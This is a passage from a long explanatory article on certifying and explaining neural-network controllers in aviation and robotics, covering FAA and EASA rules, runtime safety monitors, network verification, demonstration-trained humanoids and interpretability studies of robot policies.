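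Neither check works on a trained network. Suppose one of its weights is 0.0173. No requirement specifies that number, but setting it to zero would slightly change the output for many inputs, so nobody can call it unnecessary either. The FAA says that a designer cannot derive requirements that directly describe such a network, or show that those requirements cover the ones a level above.

Engineers also learn little from measuring test coverage. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that every neuron takes part in every calculation. A single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage, even if the network gives wrong answers for most other inputs.

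Engineers can still trace the program that runs the network. The FAA treats a trained model as a mathematical function, which engineers implement by entirely traditional methods. They can check that the aircraft's computer carries out this function correctly, and check any small differences from the computer used for training. These checks show that the aircraft has the weights the training produced, but not that those weights suit the task.

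FAA regulations require equipment to perform its intended function and manufacturers to reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. The agency expects these rules to be adequate for learned functions, but there is no accepted way to show that a network meets them.

The FAA and NASA are studying an option in which engineers would argue for three broad properties instead of tracing each line of code. They would show that they have specified the right behaviour, that the system behaves as specified, and that anything it does beyond the specification is harmless. The FAA calls the last property innocuity and considers it the largest challenge for AI. Innocuity would replace the rule against purposeless code with one that engineers can at least state for a network, though they may struggle to meet it.

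### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers give each piece of software a level from A to E, according to the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how much evidence they need. Safety rules for large aircraft also set target failure rates.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Code the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
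| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10,000,000 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No strict target | No set amount |
| E | None | None | None |

The billion came from a rough calculation. Accident records suggested that serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed all such failures together to cause at most one accident per ten million hours. They assumed an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, which limited each to one per billion hours.

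By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion flight hours without a particular failure to show with 95% confidence that it occurs at most once per billion hours. A thousand test aircraft flying day and night would take about 342 years to log those hours.

Simulation measures how often a controller fails in the simulated world, which may differ from how often it fails in flight. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, could simulate three billion hours in about four months. But if the simulator leaves out some kind of icing that makes the controller fail once in a million hours, the real failure rate is a thousand times the target, and the simulated tests would not include those failures.

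Nobody has measured a failure rate of one in a billion for conventional software either, and DO-178C does not assign software a failure rate. Regulators instead accept that engineers who follow the strictest process have probably removed the dangerous mistakes. The objection that nobody can prove a network's failure rate therefore also applies to the code the network would replace.

A second computer protects against hardware faults but not against a network's mistakes, because both copies of the network would make them at the same moment, just as the cars in Waymo's fleet would.

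### A checkable rule around an opaque controller

Engineers can also leave the network unexplained and rely on simpler components for safety. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which has a complex controller, a simple one and a switch between them. The complex controller normally drives the machine. Engineers work out the set of states from which the simple controller can still recover, and the switch gives the simple controller control before the machine leaves that set. Only the simple controller and the switch then need the most rigorous evidence.

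Sha later gave the Boeing 777 as an example of a similar idea. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, but its secondary controller was based on the control laws of the older 747.

A barrier function allows a gentler kind of monitor, which changes a command only as much as necessary. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit, and require

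*h′* ≥ −*αh*

where *h′* is the rate of change of *h* and *α* is a positive constant. The machine may approach the limit, but more and more slowly as it gets closer.

For a robot driving towards a wall, let *h* be the distance *d*. If the robot approaches at speed *v*, then *d′* = −*v*, and the rule becomes

*v* ≤ *αd*

With *α* = 0.5 per second and the wall 2 m away, the cap is 1 m/s. If the learned policy asks for 0.7 m/s, the monitor passes the command on unchanged. If it asks for 3 m/s, the robot gets 1 m/s. At 1 m from the wall the cap is 0.5 m/s. A robot that always drives at the cap follows

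*d*(*t*) = 2e^(−0.5*t*)

so it is 74 cm away after two seconds and just over 1 cm away after ten, but it never touches the wall. The proof covers every possible policy, including one with random weights.

However, the monitor needs its own model of the robot, and in this model the robot can change speed as quickly as the rule requires. To follow the cap from 2 m away, the robot must brake at *α*²*d*, or 0.5 m/s². If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.2 m/s², it needs 2.5 m to stop from 1 m/s, so it hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s even though the monitor gave the right command throughout.

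Sensor error matters too. If the sensor overstates the distance by 30 cm, the speed cap is still 0.15 m/s when the robot reaches the wall. Engineers can subtract the largest likely error from the reading and include the braking limit in the rule, but someone has to measure both. This is much less work than explaining a network, and it produces a model engineers can read.

An aircraft can't stop as a wheeled robot can, so its monitor needs a manoeuvre to fall back on. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system, in service since 2014, continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain and takes over at almost the last moment. The system has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness or become disoriented. It works regardless of why the aircraft is diving, so it would work equally well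 if a network were flying.

The FAA lists questions that engineers must answer about any such design, including whether they designed the monitor's model correctly and why the backup is not the primary system if it can guarantee safety. The second question often has a good answer, because the backup may keep the machine safe but be unable to do the machine's job, as with a delivery robot that stops before every obstacle and never delivers anything. If the backup can also do the job well, the network is hard to justify. Thompson and Welsh similarly doubted that the X-15 had needed an adaptive autopilot.

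A monitor also enforces only the limits that someone has written down. Distance to the ground is easy to write as a formula, but "this runway is closed" would be much harder because it depends on recognizing what is in the camera images. The monitor might then need a learned component too.

### Proving a limit on a network's output

Network verification works on the network itself. It uses mathematics to show that a property holds for every input in a range, including the inputs nobody tried. A very small network shows how. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and let

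*y* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

Each term is a unit of the most common kind, which outputs zero when its sum is negative and the sum otherwise. Suppose *y* is a command that must never exceed 1.5.

The quickest method tracks the range of possible values through the network. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first term is at most 1. The second term is also at most 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove that the network is safe.

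The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two terms as unrelated. The first reaches 1 only when *x*₂ is 0, whereas the second needs *x*₂ to be 1. Splitting the problem by which terms are positive solves this:

| Positive terms | *y* equals | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 1 |
| Second only | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2*x*₁ − 1 | 1 |

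So *y* never exceeds 1, and we know the network is safe for every input in the range without having to explain what either unit is for.

Another method is to split the inputs. If *x*₂ is at most a half, the second term is at most a half and *y* is at most 1.5. If *x*₂ is at least a half, the first term is at most a half and *y* is again at most 1.5. One split is therefore enough to prove the safety limit, though not the exact maximum.

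Both kinds of splitting can take a lot of computation. Two units give four cases, but 300 units give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification programs avoid checking most of these cases because many units stay positive, or stay at zero, throughout a small enough range of inputs.

The best-known early test involved ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had computed the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 units and about 13,000 weights, and took five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds.

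In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a verification program called Reluplex to check ten properties of these prototype networks. One was that a network should never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and coming nearer. The program proved some properties, found inputs that violated others, and ran out of time on a few checks. Engineers can replay the violating inputs and retrain the networks.

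Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. An annual competition has tested them on an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But these tasks are narrow, such as determining whether slight changes to a few pixels of one picture can change the classifier's answer. A verifier that can answer such a question may still be unable to prove anything useful about all the pictures a camera could take.

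Verifying a controller together with the machine it controls is harder than verifying the controller alone. A network could give sensible advice in every situation and still fail to prevent a collision, because the result depends on how the aircraft moves over many steps. The range of outcomes calculated for one step becomes the range of inputs for the next, so any overestimate compounds. If each step makes the range 10% too wide, it is about 117 times too wide after 50 steps, which is one second for a walking robot that gets 50 commands a second.

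In 2025, published proofs for complete controlled systems mostly concerned models such as a pendulum or a simplified drone. These models described the machine with about a dozen numbers or fewer, and their controllers had at most a few hundred units. The Mini-Cheetah's policy is larger, with 768 units, and the robot's feet repeatedly touch and leave the ground, which makes a proof even harder.

Airborne systems are not much further along. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) finds that learned flight control and collision avoidance have great potential, but that it is unclear how to certify them with confidence.

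Verification lets the objectors demand the analysis they wanted of conditions nobody has tested. A proof about a network can provide this analysis for a chosen property and range, but it can't reveal that the engineers forgot to list a property.

### Learned agents in a fighter aircraft

Military test pilots have gone further than civil regulators allow by relying on safeguards instead of certification. The US Air Force Test Pilot School runs experiments on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. In December 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began flying it with agents trained by reinforcement learning.

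Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off. The experimental control system could also disconnect automatically at set limits and return the aircraft to its ordinary F-16 controls, much as in the Simplex architecture. The team built up gradually from defensive manoeuvres to attacks. In September 2023 the agent fought a mock dogfight with a human pilot in another F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

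DARPA reported 21 test flights in this period and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. It did not say who won the dogfights, but the safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during them.

The flights show that a learned agent can control a fighter at close quarters, and that a team can change the agent's software quickly when the safeguards don't depend on that software. They provide almost no evidence about the agent's failure rate. Even if all 21 flights had used the same software and none had needed a takeover, the rate could still have been as high as 13% per flight. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the aircraft in May 2024 and afterwards told the Associated Press that he would trust such an agent to decide whether to launch weapons. He could judge from the ride how well the agent flew, but hardly how it would choose a target.

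### Networks that stop learning before take-off

The FAA distinguishes between "learned AI", which stays fixed in service, and "learning AI", which keeps changing. A manufacturer can test the exact version of a fixed network that will fly. If engineers retrain it on data from service, the new version needs its own safety assurance, which limits how often they can update it. Boston Dynamics can correct Spot's behavior by retraining it after a fall, but the same method would be slow and costly on an airliner.

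A network that learns in flight may change into a version nobody has tested. Its makers would have to show that the learning process can produce only safe versions. Engineers already faced this problem with the X-15's self-adjusting gains. The FAA treats networks that learn in flight as a lower priority. In 2024 it expected them to remain in early research for more than three years, but thought shared methods for highly critical fixed networks might be possible in three to five years.

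Meanwhile, the agency wants companies to begin with functions that can do little harm. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, chose one that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins described the network's operating range, training data and test results, and that the FAA agreed on a way to show that it meets the rules. The function is at level D, because a bad recommendation has minor effects and the pilot can ignore it.

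This example is also easy because the network imitates an algorithm that engineers had already written, so they can compare the two on as many inputs as they like. Engineers could likewise compare the ACAS Xu networks with their table. ANYmal's trainers had no such list of correct leg movements. The first approvals may therefore do little to help certify learned controllers for tasks where nobody can write the controller, which is where the case for learned controllers is strongest.

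The level depends on the aircraft as well as the function. The FAA says level D may be appropriate for systems that could cause a small uncrewed aircraft to lose control, so a learned flight controller could be used on small drones long before airliners.

### The rules in late 2026

US and European regulators want a common standard that does for learned functions what DO-178C does for ordinary software. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on one since 2019, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, says the first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

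The draft the committee presented covers only networks trained on examples with known correct answers and kept fixed in service. It also stops at level C, so it excludes any function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee left reinforcement learning for a second issue, and EUROCAE plans a report by June 2027 on what the standard would need to cover it. The first issue therefore excludes the kind of training that produced the walking and racing controllers, even for a function at level D.

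EASA started with general rules and the FAA with individual projects. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to its paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal, which will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, was still to come.

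The rules are a response to the EU's AI Act. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, has postponed that law's obligations for high-risk systems.

EASA has begun to consider systems other than fixed networks that advise a pilot. In June 2026, it released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", including operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). The draft does not yet permit such systems to fly. Bezzecchi and colleagues (2025) reported that EASA would at first accept learned components only below levels A and B.

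The FAA's 2024 plan included position papers on particular uses of machine learning by early 2026 but set no date for formal advisory circulars. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts.

The regulators also disagree about what to examine. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the FAA finds the draft standard too concerned with the development process and not enough with the finished network. The agency wants the standard to set requirements for the network's measurable properties, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. This position resembles the view that engineers should judge a learned controller by its results, though the FAA demands far more than a good average score.

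EASA, for its part, wants evidence about the training data and the learning process, as well as numerical limits on how much worse a network might do on new inputs. A simple limit of this kind comes from statistics. If engineers test a network on *n* independent cases, the chance that its measured error rate differs from the true one by more than *ε* is at most

2e^(−2*nε*²)

With a million test cases, this gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is within about 0.14 percentage points of the measured one. That margin may be small enough for recommending a cruising altitude, but it is far larger than one in a billion. The calculation also assumes that the test cases are typical of real flights.

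### What EASA means by an explanation

Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's definition of explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, at the right time and in the right detail. This does not require anyone to explain every weight. Engineers and investigators need enough information to find faults and justify the design, and recorded data helps them do this after an incident. Pilots need enough to interpret the output and decide what to do with it. Where nobody can fully understand the network's internal logic, EASA expects extra safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

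In its 2026 conference paper, EASA says people need information about the system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. This is much less than Parnas demanded. A manufacturer could supply much of this information for an opaque network, provided it had established the operating range.

The definition suits systems that advise the pilot better than systems that control the aircraft. A pilot has time to read why a system recommends a higher altitude, but not why it issued each of 50 commands a second. For a learned flight controller, a useful explanation might be a warning that the aircraft is leaving the conditions the network was trained for, early enough for the pilot to take over. In the X-15, a warning that the steering rockets were off would have helped Adams more than a full explanation of how the autopilot calculated its gain.

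The demand for explanations and proof has also influenced what companies try to build. EASA notes in its 2024 guidance that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards AI based on explicit knowledge and rules.

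## Robot arms and humanoids trained from demonstrations

ANYmal's engineers could write a formula to score how well the robot walked, and they used it to train a better controller than they could write by hand. Engineers often can't write a useful score for tasks like folding a towel or slicing an apple, so people do the task many times by operating the robot remotely, and a network learns to copy the recorded movements.

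### Examples in place of a score

Six numbers give the position and orientation of a wooden block. Tracking a grid of 20 by 20 points on a crumpled towel takes 1,200, and the robot's cameras can't see the points inside the folds. Animators have good equations for cloth, but to use them a robot would need those hidden positions and that towel's stiffness and friction. Cutting an apple is no easier to model, because every cut permanently changes its shape.

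A score is also difficult to design because the robot can earn a high one without folding the towel properly. If it earns more for bringing the towel's four corners closer together, it can score well by pinching them together on top of a crumpled heap. The engineer can add terms for flatness and straight edges, but a program then has to measure both in every attempt.

The Toyota Research Institute (TRI) gave its robots a task that is even harder to score. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), the robot has to core an apple, take a knife from a pot and unsheathe it, halve and slice the apple, wipe the knife, and put it away. A person can see whether this went well, but RL would require automatic scoring, perhaps over millions of attempts, in a simulator where apples split like real ones.

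With recorded examples, the training program needs no judgement of success. It takes each observation *o* and the action *a* that the person chose, and adjusts the policy *π* to reduce the average of

|*a* − *π*(*o*)|²

Engineers call this behaviour cloning, and NVIDIA's driving network learned to steer in much the same way. It goes wrong when people solve the same problem differently. Suppose half the operators move the robot's hand one unit to the left of a cup and half move it one unit to the right. If the policy predicts *p*, its average squared error is

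½(*p* − 1)² + ½(*p* + 1)² = *p*² + 1

which is smallest at *p* = 0, so the hand goes straight into the cup.

A diffusion policy avoids this. During training, the program adds random noise to a recorded movement, and the network learns to predict the noise. When the robot acts, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in several steps. This tends to produce one of the recorded ways round the cup rather than their average. But nothing in the training identifies the cup as the reason for going round.

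### Atlas and its operators

In August 2025 Boston Dynamics and TRI showed Atlas unpacking and sorting parts under the control of a large behaviour model, a single network trained on demonstrations of many tasks. Toyota (2025) reports that the robot coped when someone moved the crate, partly closed it, or put parts on the floor.

The network receives images from the cameras in Atlas's head, readings from its joints and body, and a written instruction. It returns 48 sets of positions for the hands, feet, torso, neck and grippers, covering the next 1.6 seconds. The robot usually carries out the first half of these, then takes new images and plans again. The network has 450 million adjustable numbers, about 3,000 times as many as the Mini-Cheetah's policy.

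To record the examples, an operator wears a virtual-reality headset and sees through the robot's cameras. When the operator's hand moves a centimetre, so does the robot's, and trackers on the operator's feet let Atlas step and squat as well. An MPC controller turns these movements into motor commands while keeping Atlas balanced and stopping its limbs from hitting each other. Boston Dynamics says the trained network uses the same interface as the operator, so the MPC presumably still does this work. An engineer can therefore read the planned path of each hand and the model that keeps the robot upright, but not the reason the network chose that path. (Atlas learned to carry a fridge by RL instead.)

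Boston Dynamics says rope, cloth and tyres would be extremely difficult to handle with traditional programming, but with a network, "if you can demonstrate it, the robot can learn it." Early versions could not recover when a part fell or a lid closed. Operators recorded examples of recovering from these mishaps, and the team retrained the network without changing its design. This is the same kind of repair as Spot's, except that someone has to show the robot what it should have done, so the robot can learn only what somebody can make it do by remote control.

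### TRI's blind trials

TRI tested whether a network already trained on many tasks learns a new one better than a network trained from scratch. The team trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks recorded at TRI, and then trained it further on one task at a time. For comparison, the team trained a network of the same design on only the demonstrations of that one task.

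In the tests, evaluators judged each attempt by whether the robot did the task. They answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it had grasped the apple, without knowing which network was running. For each arrangement of objects, the robot tried the networks in random order, and the evaluator reset the objects between attempts by matching the camera's view to a reference picture. Other people rechecked about a quarter of the evaluators' forms and disagreed about success in 2.3% of cases. The results come from more than 47,000 simulated trials and 1,800 real ones, with 50 real trials for each combination of task, network and condition.

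So people could say what counted as success, as defenders of learned controllers assume, but a person had to apply the standard each time.

Fifty trials sounds like a lot, but it leaves a good deal of doubt. Suppose a robot succeeds in *s* of *n* trials, and every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The probability of a true rate *p* is then proportional to

*p*ˢ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ

TRI uses this formula to show its uncertainty. For a robot that succeeds half the time, it gives these ranges:

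| Trials | Successes | 95% range for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 23% to 77% |
| 50 | 25 | 37% to 63% |
| 200 | 100 | 43% to 57% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 47% to 53% |

A second robot that succeeds in 32 of 50 trials, or 64% against the first robot's 50%, may not be better. Two equally good robots would differ by at least that much nearly one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 50% and 60%, an engineer would need almost 400 trials of each robot. The TRI team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

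TRI's conclusions mostly concern results combined across several tasks. The broadly trained network did better than the single-task network on both familiar and new tasks. On 16 familiar tasks in simulation, it was measurably better on three in ordinary conditions and on ten when the lighting, colours and camera positions were unfamiliar. It needed only a third to a fifth as many demonstrations to do equally well. In a real-world test of setting a breakfast table, the single-task network never succeeded, and the broadly trained one did better with only 15% of the demonstrations.

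The broadly trained model still needed practice on each task. Without that extra training, it did no better overall than the single-task networks, and sometimes worse. Success rates on the hardest tasks were low, partly because the team had chosen tasks difficult enough to reveal differences.

Two of the team's findings bear on the dispute over explanation because they show that tests can reveal a problem without showing engineers what to repair. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the robot stayed where it was in 89 of 200 attempts, although it didn't do this when the lighting and colours changed. In another, the broadly trained network did worse than its competitor, and the engineers found no systematic reason when they watched the robot.

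The team also discovered a bug, but only after the trials had ended. During the broad training, the program had scaled some of the data with settings meant for a different dataset, and the network had still worked well enough that nobody noticed. Because the bug was in ordinary code, the engineers could correct it, and a smaller test in simulation showed that the fix helped in unfamiliar conditions.

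The ranges in the table also apply only to the particular network tested. Training the same design again on the same data can produce a better or worse network, and the TRI team didn't measure how much worse because repeating all the trials would have been very expensive.

### Helix 02

In January 2026 the humanoid maker Figure also began using a neural network for balance. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* states that the network replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written C++.

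Helix 02 has three layers. The top one interprets the scene and the instruction. The middle one takes in readings from every camera, touch sensor and joint, and sets targets for all the joints 200 times a second. The bottom one, which replaced the code, has 10 million adjustable numbers. It keeps the robot balanced and carries out the targets 1,000 times a second.

Figure trained the bottom layer by reinforcement learning in simulation, largely by rewarding the network for reproducing examples of human movement. It used more than 1,000 hours of recordings, adapted to the robot's joints, so it didn't have to write separate rewards for walking, turning and crouching. Figure also randomized the simulation's parameters, a technique called domain randomization, to prepare the network for the real robot.

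Figure's reason for replacing the code resembles the Sussex group's argument in 1992. Lifting something changes the robot's balance, and taking a step changes what it can reach. Engineers usually write separate controllers for walking and handling objects, with rules for switching between them. Figure calls this switching slow and brittle.

An engineer can search 109,504 lines of code for the one that limits an arm's force, and change it if the limit is wrong, even though nobody can keep that much code in mind either. A trained network has no such line, but engineers can still set the limit in the motors' own electronics, where it would hold regardless of the network's output.

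In Figure's video, the robot spends four minutes emptying and reloading a dishwasher, closing a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. The Decoder points out that the dishes were plastic and that Figure didn't give an error rate or say how many attempts the video took. The task has 61 separate actions. If each succeeded 99% of the time and the robot never recovered from a mistake, it would complete the sequence 54% of the time. To finish nine times in ten, it would need a success rate of 99.83% per action. The robot can recover from some mistakes, so the real requirement is lower, but a single successful run is little evidence that the robot meets it.

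### Looking for causes inside the network

Several groups have tried to make robot policies less opaque, mostly by studying vision-language-action models. These models start from a network trained on images and text, then also learn to produce robot movements. If such a network represents a concept like "slow" in an identifiable place, an engineer might be able to read that representation or even strengthen it.

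In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) worked out which words each unit in the network would make more likely if the network were still writing text. They picked out groups of units associated with "slow", "fast", "low" and "high", then held those units at a fixed strength while a real robot arm moved toys.

Turning up "low" gave the lowest paths, and "slow" gave the shortest steps. "High" and "fast" made little difference, perhaps because the arm was already moving about as high and fast as it had learned to. The speed test compared the movements the network proposed, while the arm carried out the ordinary ones. Häon and colleagues also found that a unit that means "up" in one model or task may behave differently in another, so an engineer couldn't label the units once and rely on those labels across models and tasks.

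Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, tested their labels more strictly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the policy's internal activity *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + *α*₁*u*₁ + *α*₂*u*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant, each *u* is a fixed pattern of activity, and each *α* is its strength. Training penalizes large strengths, so at any moment nearly all of them are zero. A fixed rule then gave some patterns a label, such as "gripper closing next". The researchers counted a label as valid only if it was right at least 90% of the time the pattern was active in new recordings.

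They then forced individual patterns to be active in simulation. In OpenVLA, this produced the labelled movement for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. The share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction rose from at most a quarter to at least 92%. In another model, π0.5, the arm moved along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. Forcing the pattern for one direction reduced movement in that direction from 36% of steps to 6%. An engineer who used that label to correct the robot would have made the error worse, even though the label correctly predicted what the robot was about to do.

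In simulated tests of π0.5, an alarm based on these patterns caught 99% of failures and went off in only 3% of successful attempts. An alarm that used the network's raw activity, with no labels, was nearly as accurate. The labels can help explain a failure, for example by showing that the pattern for closing the gripper appeared before the pattern for being near the bowl. But the written diagnosis named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases with OpenVLA, about as often as a simple fixed rule. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the limited list of labels.

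Researchers can learn more by replacing a larger part of a policy's activity. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a policy that puts a tin of soup in a basket but drops the soup on the floor when somebody moves the basket 5 cm. To find out why, Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activity during one task and inserted it into the policy while the robot faced a different scene and had a different instruction. With π0.5, the robot followed the path of the first task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated attempts.

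On a real arm, Grant and colleagues recorded the controller's activity while the robot handled an object, moved the object 10 to 15 cm, and then inserted the recorded activity. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the object's old position and either picked up the wrong block or closed on empty air. The researchers conclude that the activity represents a movement to particular coordinates, not the object.

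The 99.6% figure is less surprising than it sounds because the inserted activity came from late in the network, where it may already be close to a finished movement command. Replaying it should therefore produce much the same movement. In two other models, the robot followed the old path only 52% and 57% of the time. Still, the explanation fits how robots behave when the objects they handle have moved, and engineers can use it to decide what to test. Other researchers had already found the weakness with ordinary tests, so here too the explanation came after the failure.

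A simpler explanation may be enough for some policies. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) suggests that diffusion policies mostly find the training image nearest to what the camera sees and replay the movement that went with it. Even when shown pictures of cats and dogs, such a policy returned a movement from its training data. The paper proposes replacing the network with a lookup table that does the same matching explicitly and flags images that are too unfamiliar. An engineer could then see which demonstration the robot was copying, but would still not know whether copying it was safe.

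Before approving a robot for use near people, an engineer would want evidence across the whole operating range that, for example, "the gripper never closes on a hand". A label that is right 90% of the time in a few benchmark tasks falls far short of that standard, but it may be good enough for a run-time monitor that stops the arm when something looks wrong, provided that stopping is safe.

### Brooks on touch

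Rodney Brooks, whose group at MIT built robots from layers of simple behaviours, doubts that humanoids will learn to use their hands from the data companies are collecting. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025), he objects more to the lack of touch data than to the networks being opaque.

He points out that the great successes of learning in speech, images and text all relied on data that engineers already knew how to record and prepare. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back, though people depend on it. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure. In a Swedish experiment, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. When her fingertips were numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

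A reader replied to the essay by citing a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity was very different from what factory work and nursing require, and that nobody without touch could find the right object in a bag by feel.

The essay criticizes Figure and Tesla for relying on video. Four months later, Helix 02 had cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that could detect a force of three grams, so Figure seems to agree that vision isn't enough. The network in TRI's study received no touch data, yet it completed at least part of the apple task in every trial. This suggests that touch matters more for some jobs than others, and that robots could be useful without hands as capable as a human's.

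Brooks expects that no one will profitably deploy humanoids with even minimal dexterity for more than ten years. In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the remaining gap a "few-years-away problem," according to Scientific American. Both men have a commercial interest in the question. Nvidia makes chips for training robots, while Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has potential investors who ask why the robots don't have legs.

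### Three metres from a walking robot

Brooks also advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-sized humanoid while it is walking, however well it uses its hands. Such robots balance by making rapid corrections with powerful motors, and if one falls anyway, its legs can swing fast enough to injure someone badly.

A small humanoid gives a misleading impression of the danger. If an engineer doubles every length, the robot has eight times the volume and so about eight times the mass. Brooks concludes that it needs eight times the energy. In a fall the factor is 16, because the heavier body also drops twice as far:

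| | Small robot | Full-sized robot |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.85 m | 1.7 m |
| Mass | 8.75 kg | 70 kg |
| Energy of a fall from standing | 36 J | 584 J |

(The masses are illustrative, and the centre of mass is halfway up.) If the larger robot tips over like a rigid rod with its feet on the ground, its head lands at

√(3*gL*) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7.1 metres per second

or about 25 km/h, before counting anything the motors add.

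A lighter body, padding or a controlled way of going down could make this fall less dangerous, whereas explaining the network would not soften it. An engineer could measure the effect of these changes by dropping the robot onto force sensors.

### A safety engineer's lawsuit

In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California. CNBC reported that he had warned its executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. According to his complaint, a malfunctioning robot had already cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Gruendel says that Figure weakened a safety plan he had presented to investors and fired him in September, days after his most direct written warnings.

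Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called his allegations "falsehoods" that it would discredit in court. The complaint alone doesn't establish that his allegations are true.

Most of the reported allegations concern how hard the robot can hit and whether managers listened to the person responsible for safety. These would matter just as much if the robot's software were hand-written. But an opaque controller makes the safety engineer's job harder. The engineer can't inspect the software to find out when the robot might strike at full strength, and has to rely more on physical limits and tests.

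### Rules for machines that learn and machines that fall

The EU's new Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It has specific requirements for systems with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that comes from machine learning. If such a system performs a safety function, the manufacturer can't simply declare that it meets the rules, and an outside body has to assess it.

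This depends on what the network does. A policy that folds towels doesn't perform a safety function if a separate, conventional system keeps the arm slow and stops it when someone comes close. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to keep learned components out of the safety system, as aircraft engineers do when they use a run-time monitor. Balance is harder to separate from safety, because a humanoid that loses its balance may fall on someone. It's also unclear whether a network counts as self-evolving if its makers stop it from learning before they sell the robot.

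The Regulation has further requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and space. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time. Software that performs safety functions must record data on its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. An engineer could meet most of these requirements with limits and logs. None of them requires an explanation of every movement, but the manufacturer must define the task, which is awkward if it sells the robot as able to do anything.

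When someone presses the emergency stop on an ordinary factory robot, the motors lose power and brakes hold the arm still. A humanoid that loses power may collapse, and Brooks thinks this will make approval much harder for humanoids than for wheeled robots, which have already been difficult to get approved.

In 2025 a working group of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was drafting a standard for this problem, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots that must keep correcting their balance to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. A reply to Brooks's essay, apparently from the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said that keeping the robot in an area without people is already an accepted solution. The writer called a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave that area "conservative", and Brooks questioned that description in his answer.

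## Public debates among roboticists since 2016

Roboticists have publicly debated learned controllers at their conferences since at least 2016. That year they debated whether robots should rely on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. By 2025 they were debating whether robots would still need anything else, such as equations that describe how a machine moves.

### Few sceptics in 2016

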